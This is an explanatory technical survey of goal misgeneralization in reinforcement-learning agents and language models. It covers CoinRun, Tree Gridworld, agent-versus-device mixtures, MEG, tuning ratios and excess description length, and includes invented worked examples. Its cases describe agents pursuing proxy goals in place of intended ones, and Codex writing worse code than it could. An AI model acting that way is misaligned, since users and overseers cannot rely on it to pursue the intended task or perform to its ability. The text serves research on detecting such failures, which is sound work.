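In Tree Gridworld, an agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops on a 10-by-10 grid. New trees appear more often when more trees are standing. The chance of a new one appearing is about 29 per cent with nine of a possible ten trees left, about 9 per cent with one, and one in a million with none. The agent learns continuously and the world never resets, so the agent's own chopping changes the conditions it meets. As it got better at chopping, it usually destroyed every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave enough trees standing.

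The experimenters wanted to know how keen the agent was to chop at each stage. They took the policy at that stage, placed it in a world with *n* trees that grew back immediately, and ran it for 200 steps. They then calculated its affinity for trees:

*a*<sub>*n*</sub>(π) = (ρ<sub>*n*</sub>(π) − ρ<sub>*n*</sub>(random)) / (ρ<sub>*n*</sub>(greedy) − ρ<sub>*n*</sub>(random))

Here ρ<sub>*n*</sub>(π) is the total reward of policy π, and the other two terms are the average total rewards of a random policy, which moves at random, and a greedy policy, which always goes for trees. An affinity of 0 means the policy chops no more than the random one, and 1 means it matches the greedy one. The measurement was repeated 100 times for each number of trees from 1 to 10.

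An agent with low affinity may be unable to chop trees efficiently, or it may be leaving them alone. The results for different numbers of trees can help tell these apart. Late in training, the agent had almost no affinity when one to six trees were standing, but its affinity rose sharply at seven. An agent that chops well at seven trees has not lost the skill, so its low affinity at six looks like restraint. Shah and colleagues caution that the agent had already removed the nearest trees in the real run, so the remaining ones tended to be farther away than the randomly placed trees in the test worlds.

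The same formula can measure competence at any goal a tester can score. The tester takes the policy's score on that goal, subtracts an unskilled policy's score, and divides by the difference between an expert policy's score and the unskilled policy's. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a competition that used this kind of formula to average scores across the Procgen games. The constants were approximate bounds on the possible scores, so the result almost always fell between 0 and 1. In a shifted test, a value below 0 is meaningful because it shows that the policy did worse than an unskilled one. The Cultural Transmission agent with the anti-expert would score well below 0 on the intended goal and, judging by its path, near 1 on following its partner.

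The normalized score depends heavily on which unskilled policy sets the lower end of the scale. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* uses a policy trained with its observations blanked out. This blind policy scores 5 out of 10 in ordinary CoinRun, which means it gets the coin in half the levels, and 4 out of 10 in the harder version of the original Maze game. An agent that finishes 75 per cent of CoinRun levels has a normalized score of 0.75 if the lower end is zero, but only 0.5 if the lower end is the blind policy. A tester who uses zero may therefore report retained skill on levels that a policy can finish without seeing anything.

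The upper end of the scale is the best possible return, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate exactly for their cheese maze. If the shortest path to the cheese has *d* steps, it is γ<sup>*d*−1</sup>, where γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later reward worth less. For a set of test levels that includes unsolvable ones, they suggest comparing a policy with agents trained only on levels of that kind. When the Procgen designers couldn't calculate the best score, they ran training for much longer than usual, to 8 billion steps, and used the score it reached.

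### From counts to a verdict

The counts in this example are invented. A tester runs one CoinRun agent on 200 shifted levels, each with the coin somewhere in the middle. The tester changes the game so that touching the coin removes it without ending the episode. The agent therefore faces every hazard whether or not it touches the coin.

| Invented counts | Touched the coin | Missed the coin | Total |
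|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the end | 44 | 126 | 170 |
| Died or got stuck | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 52 | 148 | 200 |

The agent reached the end on 85 per cent of the levels, with a 95 per cent interval of about 80 to 90 per cent. On 200 ordinary levels, the same agent reached the end 184 times, or 92 per cent. The drop is 7 points, with an interval of about 1 to 13, so the agent has probably lost some skill, though perhaps very little.

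The bottom of the scale is set by a blind policy, which reached the end on 100 of 200 shifted levels, and the top by an agent trained directly to reach the end, which did so on 190. The tested agent's competence at reaching the end is therefore (0.85 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or about 0.78. The two reference rates are also estimates from 200 levels each, and including their uncertainty gives an interval from about 0.65 to 0.90.

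The tester then makes the coin invisible on the same levels, and the agent hits it 46 times, compared with 52 when it was visible. An agent trained with randomly placed coins collects 180. On a scale from 0 at the tested agent's accidental rate to 1 at the rate of the agent trained with randomly placed coins, the tested agent's competence at getting the coin is (0.26 − 0.23) / (0.90 − 0.23), or about 0.04. The difference between visible and invisible coins is 3 percentage points, with an interval from roughly −5 to +11, so the agent may still be weakly attracted to the coin.

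This agent fails mainly because of its goal. It missed the coin on 148 levels and went on to reach the end on 126 of them (85 per cent). On the other 22, it died or got stuck, and these failures are harder to classify. Some may involve lost skill, but the agent also failed to finish 8 per cent of ordinary levels. The intervals reflect only the random choice of levels, not differences between agents trained by the same procedure.

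Counting only the 170 episodes that reached the end would overstate the agent's ability to cross the level, because it would leave out the 30 in which the agent died or got stuck. The same limit applies to the permeable-wall test, in which Langosco and colleagues counted what the agent did in the 114 cases where it reached the wall. Those are the right cases for studying what it does at the wall, but they can't show how often it gets there. Selecting among training runs can have a similar effect. For Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues trained 10 agents for each episode length and discarded the best and the worst, so their averages describe typical agents.

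The choice of candidate goal can also inflate a competence score. Langosco and colleagues proposed a goal to explain each agent's behaviour. They acknowledge that other goals might explain it too, but consider one plausible goal enough for their purposes. However, a tester who chooses the goal after watching the agent can give almost any behaviour a high score. An agent that falls into the first chasm of every level, for example, would score well if the tester decided that falling into chasms was its goal.

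Choosing the goal on one set of levels and measuring competence on another keeps the tester from mistaking a few lucky episodes for skill. It doesn't rule out falling into the first chasm as the goal, because the agent will do that on the new levels too. Shah and colleagues require a non-trivial task on which the agent scores close to the best possible. The normalized measure helps enforce this requirement. A blind policy that runs to the right also falls into the first chasm, as would an expert trained to get there, so the two ends of the scale are almost the same and leave no range in which to measure skill.

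## Testing whether the behaviour is directed at any goal

If an agent runs right and falls into the first chasm of every level, we don't need a goal to explain its behaviour, because the rule "hold the right-hand key and never jump" predicts the same thing. To find out whether a policy is pursuing any goal, a tester can compare whether goals or rules of this kind better predict what it does.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They call a system an agent when an observer describes it by the goal it pursues, and a device when the observer describes it by an input-output rule. They took the contrast from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining a thing by physics from explaining it as if it had beliefs and desires. Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone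 wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. In contrast, a mechanical description of the network that chooses moves in the go program AlphaGo is mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at go" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

### Two predictions of the same path

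The tester doesn't know in advance which goal or which rule to consider, so Orseau and colleagues average over many of each. Langosco and colleagues adopted the method and wrote the two averages, called mixtures, as follows:

*p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ | *R*) η<sub>agt</sub>(*R*)

*p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ | *d*) η<sub>dev</sub>(*d*)

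τ is a trajectory, the record of what the system observed and did. In the first line, *R* is a candidate reward function, *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ | *R*) is the probability that a system pursuing *R* would produce τ, and η<sub>agt</sub>(*R*) is the weight the tester gives *R* before seeing any behaviour. In the second line, *d* is a candidate device, *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ | *d*) is the probability that it would produce τ, and η<sub>dev</sub>(*d*) is its weight. Each set of weights sums to 1. A mixture predicts a trajectory well if at least one member does and its weight is not too small.

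If the tester considers agents and devices equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

*P*(agent | τ) = *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) / (*p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) + *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ))

Real policies make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues let the goal-pursuer choose a wrong action with probability ε, and average over all values of ε from 0 to 1 because they don't know it. If there are four possible moves and only one is best at each step, a path of 20 best moves has probability 1/21 under the right goal, compared with about 1 in a trillion under random guessing. If 5 of the 20 moves are wrong, the probability under the right goal falls to about 1 in 79 million, which is still about 14,000 times the probability under random guessing. The test can therefore recognize a goal even when the policy makes mistakes pursuing it.

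They tried this on hand-made paths in a grid with four coloured balloons, which were the only candidate goals. Their devices reacted to the type of cell in front of them and to their own last move. For each path, they reported the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture gave it. Lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of 3 means that one probability is about 20 times the other. Running in circles for 25 steps scored 18.0 as a device and 37.5 as an agent, so the device explanation was much better. A direct walk to the magenta balloon scored 18.2 as a device and 11.3 as an agent. A path that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough, scored 83.5 as a device and 72.0 as an agent, so the agent explanation was still better.

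### A formal definition of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition on these mixtures. In their Definition 2.1, a policy π undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) > *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ) holds on average for the trajectories it produces in the shifted environment. The tester can then work out which goals best explain a trajectory:

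η<sub>agt</sub>(*R* | τ) ∝ *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ | *R*) η<sub>agt</sub>(*R*)

The left-hand side is the weight of goal *R* after the tester has seen τ, and ∝ means "is proportional to". In CoinRun, weight should shift from "get the coin" to "get to the right-hand end".

Definition 2.1 doesn't require the policy's goal to be wrong. Suppose a policy heads for the right square but takes such a roundabout route that time runs out. Its reward is low, but its path may still look like an agent's, in which case it would count as goal misgeneralization under Definition 2.1. The group's informal definition excludes this case because it requires the policy to pursue a different goal from the intended one. A tester can add this requirement by checking that the updated weights favour some other goal.

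### The check on a 20-by-20 grid

Langosco's group tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with walls and four possible moves. They fixed a start square *s* and a goal square *g*, then generated four kinds of trajectory, each from a random starting square.

| Kind of trajectory | Goal's position | Path | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Reported *P*(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | *g* | Shortest path to *g* | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
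| Goal misgeneralization | Random | Shortest path to *g* | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | *g* | Random moves for 50 steps; if they meet the shortest path from *s* to *g*, the policy follows it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Random | Shortest path to the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The mixture columns again give negative logarithms. The agent mixture weighted every accessible square equally as a possible goal, and also included the true goal. With at most about 400 candidates, not knowing the goal in advance added at most about 6, the logarithm of 400, to the agent's number. The experimenters averaged over the error rate as before. Every device rule had equal weight, and its only input was whether the cell the device faced was empty, a wall, the start or the goal.

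In the goal-misgeneralization row, the agent mixture is favoured by 15.9, or odds of about 8 million to one. The robust policy also counts as an agent. Both policies walk purposefully to a square, so the mixtures can't separate them without the reward, which is low for the policy that fails.

The result for capability failure is much closer. With equal priors, the probability of an agent is e<sup>−72</sup> / (e<sup>−72</sup> + e<sup>−69</sup>) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>3</sup>), or about 0.047. The reported value is 0.0674, which corresponds to a gap of 2.63 instead of 3. Rounding is enough to explain this, since unrounded values such as 71.8 and 69.2 would print as 72 and 69. Averaging over several trajectories could also have raised the figure. For example, two trajectories with gaps of 2 and 4 have an average gap of 3, but their probabilities, 0.119 and 0.018, average about 0.069. But the table's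 caption refers to the four trajectories that the paper illustrates and doesn't mention averaging, so rounding is the simpler explanation.

Guessing each of 50 moves at random from four options would score 50 × ln 4, or 69.3. The device mixture's 69 is no real improvement on that, and the agent mixture did slightly worse, so the verdict "device" doesn't mean the experimenters found a rule behind the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result with a random walk of 100 steps, which scored 141.6 as a device and 144.1 as an agent. Guessing would have scored 138.6. They note that random behaviour is hard to explain either way. The gap was no larger than for 50 steps, although the grids and candidate goals differed. Both mixtures can fit a random walk with a very high error rate, so a longer walk adds little evidence for either. A tester could add the score for guessing as a third column,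 to separate policies that follow a rule from those that neither mixture can explain.

These lopsided gaps also affect how to read "on average" in Definition 2.1. If the tester averages the logarithms, one purposeful episode with a gap of 15.9 outweighs five random ones with a gap of 3 in the other direction. A policy that walked purposefully on one level in five and randomly on the rest would then count as goal-directed, though most people would say it had lost its skill. Reporting the share of episodes in which the agent mixture wins would avoid this problem.

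### How much the check establishes

The check shows that the calculation gives the expected answers on clear-cut cases. The experimenters generated the trajectories by rule, using shortest paths for the competent policies and a random walk for most of the incompetent policy. They did not run the calculation on the networks they trained on Procgen games, so the conclusion that those networks pursued goals is based on watching and counting what they did.

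Trained networks can also fail in more orderly ways than a random walk. Suppose a policy stands below a wall and presses "up" 50 times. The rule "when facing a wall, press up" predicts this. If reaching a goal doesn't end the episode, the goal of staying on that square predicts it too, because any other move would take the policy off the square. In the set-up that Langosco's group used, both explanations predict the presses equally well. But the rule specifies one of four actions, while the goal specifies one of about 400 squares, so the rule, which is the device explanation, is favoured by about 100 to 1.

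Orseau's original device mixture brings the result close to a tie. It averages over every set of probabilities with which a device might choose the four moves, so it spreads its weight more thinly. It gives the 50 presses a probability of about 1 in 23,400, compared with about 1 in 20,400 under an agent mixture with 400 goals. The behaviour and what the device sees are unchanged, so the different result comes only from how the tester distributes weight among devices.

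The candidate goals can matter even more. One of Orseau's trajectories heads for one balloon, then turns and goes to another. An agent mixture with a fixed goal scored 92.1 on it, against 64.5 for the device mixture (lower is better), so the path looked like a device's. When the researchers allowed the goal to change occasionally, the agent mixture scored 30.3 and the verdict reversed. Another trajectory turned whenever it met a wall, and scored 20.1 as a device and 45.6 as an agent. Orseau and colleagues remark that an observer may be tempted to say this system wants to avoid walls, but avoiding walls wasn't among the four candidate goals, so the agent mixture couldn't use it to explain the path.

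The device class could also be much richer than rules about the cell in front. A device given its row and column could store the best move for every square. After enough episodes, it would predict a corner-seeking mouse almost as well as the goal does. The goal would keep its early lead because it is a shorter description, but the lead would stop growing.

Orseau and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which the mixture contains every computable device and each extra bit in a device's description halves its weight. Some of these devices contain a program that takes any goal and works out the best actions for it. The device explanation can therefore score below the agent explanation by no more than the penalty for this program's length, however purposeful the behaviour. A prior that also penalises computing time weakens this limit, but then everything might look like an agent, because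 the agent mixture isn't penalised for the time its planning takes. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by lowering a goal's weight from 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> to 2<sup>−2ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the length of the goal's description in bits. For a 10-bit goal, this lowers the weight from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a million.

This sensitivity would be a problem for CoinRun. The goal "move right" is about as long as the rule "press right, and jump when something is in the way", so the CoinRun agent may be closer to Dennett's thermostat than to AlphaGo. The corner-seeking mouse is a better candidate for agency, because finding the way to one corner through thousands of different mazes takes more than a short rule about the nearest wall.

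Orseau and colleagues present the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the computation "quickly becomes intractable" in large, complex environments. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, because systems of several agents don't fit it naturally. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and environment, and they question the division itself.

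### Measuring predictability without devices

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, dropped the device mixture. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), depends on how much better a goal predicts a policy's actions than random guessing does. They consider policies at every level of competence at a goal *U*, and at each level they choose the one that is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a family of policies π<sub>β</sub>, where β controls how strongly the policy favours better actions. For an environment in which the policy sees the full state, the measure is

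MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max<sub>β</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ( log π<sub>β</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

where *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the action at step *t*, *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the state, *n* is the number of available actions, and E<sub>π</sub> is an average over what the tested policy π does.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and makes one move. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best π<sub>β</sub> gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average log probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with ln ½, or −0.69, for random guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves.

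A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a preference about cheese predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for policies that do worse than random. A tester looking for wrong goals needs that sign, because without it a policy that reliably does the opposite of the intended task would score the same as one that reliably does the task.

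If the goal is unknown, the tester searches a class of goals for the one that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this with a small neural network that assigned a value to each state. They tried both versions of the test in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which the agent has to reach the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes pushes it upwards.

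In one experiment, the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. An optimal policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. They attribute the overall fall to many policies doing well on an easy task, which makes success weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the best goal the search found stayed between 32 and 36, because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to have a narrower goal.

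The other experiment tested policies that pursued the true reward but sometimes chose actions at random. As expected, the scores fell towards zero as the share of random actions rose. But even when only 10 per cent of actions were random, the score on the true reward was 2.4, compared with 26.1 for the best goal found by the search. This policy had the right goal and made errors, but a tester might take such a gap as a sign of a wrong goal. The gap probably arose because π<sub>β</sub> makes mistakes less often when they would lose more reward, while the tested policies made mistakes regardless of how much reward they would lose, including next to the cliff. The verdict can therefore depend as much on the model of how a policy makes mistakes as on the policy's goal.

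MEG also has no fixed scale, because its maximum grows with the number of decisions and the number of options at each one. It measures how predictable the policy is in the situations it encounters, so, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if one early action sends them to different parts of the environment. MEG also can't separate a goal from a proxy that predicts the same moves. The researchers suggest that deliberately changing the environment might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

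### Asking whether optimization produced the policy

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid listing goals. They ask whether a policy looks more like the product of optimizing some reward or like a policy picked at random:

*G*(π) = *P*(π | random reward, then a near-optimal policy for it) / *P*(π | random policy)

A value of 1 favours neither source. Computing these probabilities directly is impractical, so a classifier is trained to tell apart equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If the classifier gives a probability *p* that a policy came from optimization, then *G* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.8 gives a *G* of 4. A variant uses sparse rewards, which are zero or nearly zero in most situations, on the assumption that earning them requires more planning.

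In 10,000 small random environments with 10 states and 4 actions each, the best clue to whether a policy had been optimized for some reward was whether it stayed where it was. Random policies did this more often, while optimized policies tended to keep more states within reach. This clue could mislead a tester in CoinRun, where an agent that had learned to wait at the end wall would also stay in one place and could be mistaken for a random policy.

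Xu and Rivera's results in a larger environment, a simulated taxi with 500 states, give reason for caution about using this measure to diagnose failures. The classifier learned to separate policies trained on sparse rewards from policies trained on dense ones. They then took policies trained on the normal taxi task and changed 70 to 80 of their actions at random, which made the policies get stuck in loops. This is close to a deliberate capability failure and should have lowered the ratings, but they stayed about the same. Xu and Rivera report this as a failed test and call the taxi results inconclusive overall.

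They also fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word) and others on only one or ten tokens. A classifier given the models' internal activations could rank the models by how sparse their feedback had been, even when the fine-tuning used a different set of problems. This shows that the training method left a detectable trace, but not that the sparsely trained models pursued goals more than the others did.

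This work has not produced a standard measure of goal-directedness. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats finding a definition of "goal" precise enough to measure in an AI system as an open problem. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such measures can only show how well a formal model fits a system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for goal-related information inside the model, because the assumptions needed to identify a goal from behaviour are unlikely to hold for these agents.

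*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids having to identify an unknown goal by giving the model a task and measuring how fully it uses its capabilities on that task. The score is 0 for random performance and 1 for the best performance that the model's own capabilities allow. In one task, the model has to measure blocks and build a tower from them. A model that measures badly won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows. The score therefore depends on a separate estimate of the model's capabilities, and a score above 1 would mean that this estimate was too low.

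## Testing whether the intended task was still within reach

A policy can pursue the wrong goal skilfully and still be unable to do what its designers wanted. The CoinRun agent runs to the end of a level without much trouble, but if it never learned to recognize a coin anywhere else, it could not have pursued the moved coin even if that had been its goal. Shah and colleagues would call that a capability failure, so under their definition a tester has to find out whether the policy could have done the intended task in the new conditions.

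### Capability as quick tuning

Watching a policy often doesn't show whether it could still do the intended task, because it spends its time on something else. Shah and colleagues instead consider how much tuning the task would take. They call a model capable of a task X in a setting Y if someone can tune it to do X well in Y quickly compared with learning X from scratch. Tuning can mean rewording the model's prompt or training it further on a small amount of data. They call the model's behaviour consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well in that setting without tuning. This definition doesn't require the network to represent the goal anywhere.

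Goal misgeneralization then requires three things in the test setting:

1. The model's capabilities include those it needs to achieve the intended goal.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The first condition is the one that Shah and colleagues add. Definition 2.1, from Langosco's group, requires only low reward and goal-directed behaviour.

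Shah and colleagues took their account of capability, which they call provisional, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). In one experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether Codex, a language model for writing programs, sometimes wrote worse code than it could. They put three solved problems before each new one. Codex made more errors when the solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and an instruction to write correct code regardless helped only a little. Chen and colleagues treated the better code that followed correct solutions as evidence that Codex was capable of writing it.

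They also saw that this argument would fail if the buggy examples were so unfamiliar that they impaired the model. Codex would then have been unable to write good code after such a prompt, and the experiment would have found a loss of skill. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because similar bugs are common in code on GitHub. The words "in setting Y" in the later definition address the same problem. A model that writes good code after clean examples hasn't been shown to have that ability after buggy ones until a little tuning gets it to write good code there too.

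### Booking flights

Shah and colleagues work through the definition on a toy system with no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, from records of her past choices. It describes each flight by its cost, number of stops and whether any part is at night. It multiplies each of these three features by a weight, adds up the results and books the flight with the highest total. It learns by searching for weights that reproduce Alice's choices.

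Alice's true weights are [−1, −5, −3], so she dislikes cost, stops and night flights. The assistant happens to learn [1, −5, 2], which still penalizes stops but favours expensive flights and night flights. The first two lists below follow from the constraints Shah and colleagues give for the training data. The third is an invented test list.

| List | Cost | Stops | Night | Total with Alice's weights | Total with learned weights |
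|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 7 | 0 | Yes | **−10** | **9** |
| | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| Training 2 | 8 | 0 | Yes | **−11** | **10** |
| | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |
| Test (invented) | 3 | 0 | No | **−3** | 3 |
| | 5 | 0 | Yes | −8 | 7 |
| | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | **11** |

In both training lists Alice took the only non-stop flight, so any weights that penalize stops heavily enough reproduce her choice. In the test list every flight is non-stop, so only the other two weights affect the ranking. The learned weights rank these flights in the reverse of Alice's order, and the assistant books the one she would like least.

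Shah and colleagues need to decide what counts as quick tuning before they can say what this assistant is capable of. They call this "a thorny question" and simplify it by assuming that tuning means setting the three weights directly. The assistant is then capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because the weights [1, 0, 0] achieve that. It is not capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because none of its features records that number. It also can't be tuned to prefer one-stop trips to both nonstop and two-stop trips, even though it has a feature for the number of stops, because a single weight can only reward more stops or fewer.

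The assistant could plainly have used Alice's own weights and booked the right flight. It didn't, and its choices fit another goal, so all three conditions hold. This case is easy to judge because the goal is stored in three meaningful numbers, while the skill is in the features and the search for the highest total. A tester can therefore replace the goal without changing the skill. The weights of a trained network aren't labelled as goal or skill.

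### What the deep-learning examples tested

Shah and colleagues report no tuning test for any of their deep-learning examples. One of their criteria for choosing examples was that the model "visibly retains" clear capabilities after the shift, and they established this from its behaviour and scores.

Indirect evidence of capability is sometimes nearly as good as a direct test. In Monster Gridworld, the agent trained on short episodes still ate some apples once the monsters were gone, so it could evidently collect them. In another example, Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, was given a prompt containing ten worked arithmetic problems, each with two unknown variables whose values the model had to request from the user. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked for the value of 6, but it answered correctly once the user supplied it, so it was able to do the sum. Chen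 and colleagues allow for this kind of evidence, reasoning that a model that can do one task can also do any other task the first requires. The experimenters could also have easily tested Gopher directly by replacing one of the ten worked problems with one that had no unknowns.

There is less evidence that the intended task was still within reach for the agent that followed its partner around the coloured spheres. Its path shows that it could cross the terrain and imitate another agent, the two capabilities Shah and colleagues list for it. But the intended behaviour required finding an order from rewards alone, which neither capability demonstrates. The agent could observe its past reward, but that doesn't show it could use the information. It may have practised exploring in training, when it did not always have a partner. If it hadn't learned to explore, and couldn't learn quickly, this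 example would be a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition.

Their CoinRun replication leaves a similar gap. The agents trained with the coin in varied places show that a network of that design can learn the intended task, but they don't show how close the original agent was to performing that task.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) came closer to a tuning test in *CoinRun*, although their aim was to show that their company's proprietary algorithm, ACE, could correct an agent's goal without receiving any reward in the new levels. Their standard agent trained for 200 million time steps with the coin at the right-hand end, then got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 shifted levels. A crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. ACE compared data from 50 shifted levels with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, roughly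 "get to the right" and "get the coin". A person who saw one typical image for each could pick the second. After training with that reward for 100,000 further time steps on shifted levels, the ACE agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of shifted levels.

The 100,000 extra steps are 0.05 per cent of the standard agent's training, which looks quick. The agent also turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall. But it still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and Armstrong and colleagues don't report how a new network would have done after the same number of steps. The result also doesn't show that the agent could already recognize a displaced coin before the extra training. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so that training covered at least 100 levels, which may have been enough to teach the agent to do so.

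### Counting training steps

The words "compared with learning X from scratch" suggest a simple ratio:

*q* = *N*<sub>tuned</sub> / *N*<sub>scratch</sub>

*N*<sub>tuned</sub> is the number of further training steps the policy needs to reach a chosen score on the intended task in the new conditions. *N*<sub>scratch</sub> is the number an untrained network of the same design needs to reach that score with the same conditions and training algorithm. If *N*<sub>tuned</sub>/*N*<sub>scratch</sub> is near 0, the policy had already learned most of what the task requires, and if it is near 1, the earlier training helped little.

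In an invented example, the target is to collect the coin on 85 per cent of shifted CoinRun levels. The agent that runs past coins needs 3 million further training steps to reach it, and a new network needs 60 million, so *q* is 0.05. Most testers would probably call that quick and conclude that the agent was capable of the intended task.

Suppose the tester adds a control, an agent that has never seen a coin and was trained only to reach the end of levels. It needs only 3.3 million further steps, a ratio of 0.055. Nearly all of the saving therefore came from knowing how to cross a level, and the first agent's low ratio is no evidence that it could recognize coins. Under a literal reading of the definition, both agents are capable of collecting coins. If the control had needed 30 million steps, the first agent's 3 million would have suggested that it retained some skill specific to coins.

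A commenter on *2-D Robustness* proposed counting the training steps a new system needs to match the original policy at that policy's apparent goal. The commenter hoped that this measure would depend less on human judgement of competence and would let testers compare the capability robustness of different systems.

This count measures competence at the apparent goal, while *q* measures the distance to the intended one, so a tester could use both. The count would help with the agent that falls into the first chasm of every level. A new system would learn to do that very quickly, so doing it shows almost no competence. Reaching the far wall alive would take much longer to learn.

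The proposal has weaknesses beyond the need to infer the right reward. Some tasks are slow to learn because reward is rare, even though the finished behaviour is simple. The form of the inferred reward also affects the count. Rewarding every step to the right and rewarding only arrival at the far wall can lead to much the same policy, but a new system would usually learn much sooner from the first. The commenter also considered training the new system to copy the original's actions, which would avoid inferring a reward, but was less sure how to tell when the copy matched the original's competence.

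### Whether tuning reveals a skill or teaches it

A low ratio doesn't show whether tuning uncovered a skill the policy already had or quickly taught it a new one. Chen and colleagues accept fine-tuning as evidence of capability when it uses much less data than the original training, and they say suitable techniques draw on latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities". That description restates the distinction the test is supposed to draw, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

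The two groups also compare tuning with different things. Chen and colleagues compare the tuning data with everything the model trained on before, while Shah and colleagues compare tuning with learning the particular task from scratch. Suppose a language model trained on a trillion words needs another 10 million to master a simple puzzle, and a new network also needs 10 million. The tuning set is tiny by the first standard, at a hundred-thousandth of the original training data. The ratio is 1 by the second standard, because the model had no head start over the new network. Neither group says how small the fraction has to be.

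Recent work on language models has tried to put a measurement behind the distinction. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent skill and an absent one can look identical before tuning, and that accuracy can improve with more data in both cases. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is the amount of generally useful information that a model takes in from its tuning data:

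EDL = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> − *L*<sub>final</sub>)

Here ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's prediction error on the *i*th example, measured in bits just before it trains on that example, and *L*<sub>final</sub> is the finished model's average error on new examples. The sum therefore adds up the gaps between the model's error on each tuning example and its final average error.

In two invented training runs of 1,000 examples, both models start with an error of 3 bits and finish at 0.5. The first model's error is 3 bits on the first example, 1.5 on the second and 0.5 on all the rest, for an EDL of 2.5 + 1, or 3.5 bits. The second model's error falls steadily over the whole run and averages 1.25 bits above its final value, for an EDL of about 1,250 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the first needed little more than a hint about which skill to use.

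Donoway and colleagues explain how a single example can be enough to show a model which kind of answer the tester wants. For instance, "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?". When a task has many separate parts to learn, each further example becomes more valuable until the model has seen all the parts. They also warn that a model may use its first examples to learn the answer format, so they recommend scoring only the answers themselves. Their illustrations are simplified mathematical models of learning, and they note that EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the data and the model.

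*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to language models on tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large share of the model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked this pattern to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) instead limits how many of the model's parameters tuning can change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully tuned one. Closing 95 per cent of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a large model.

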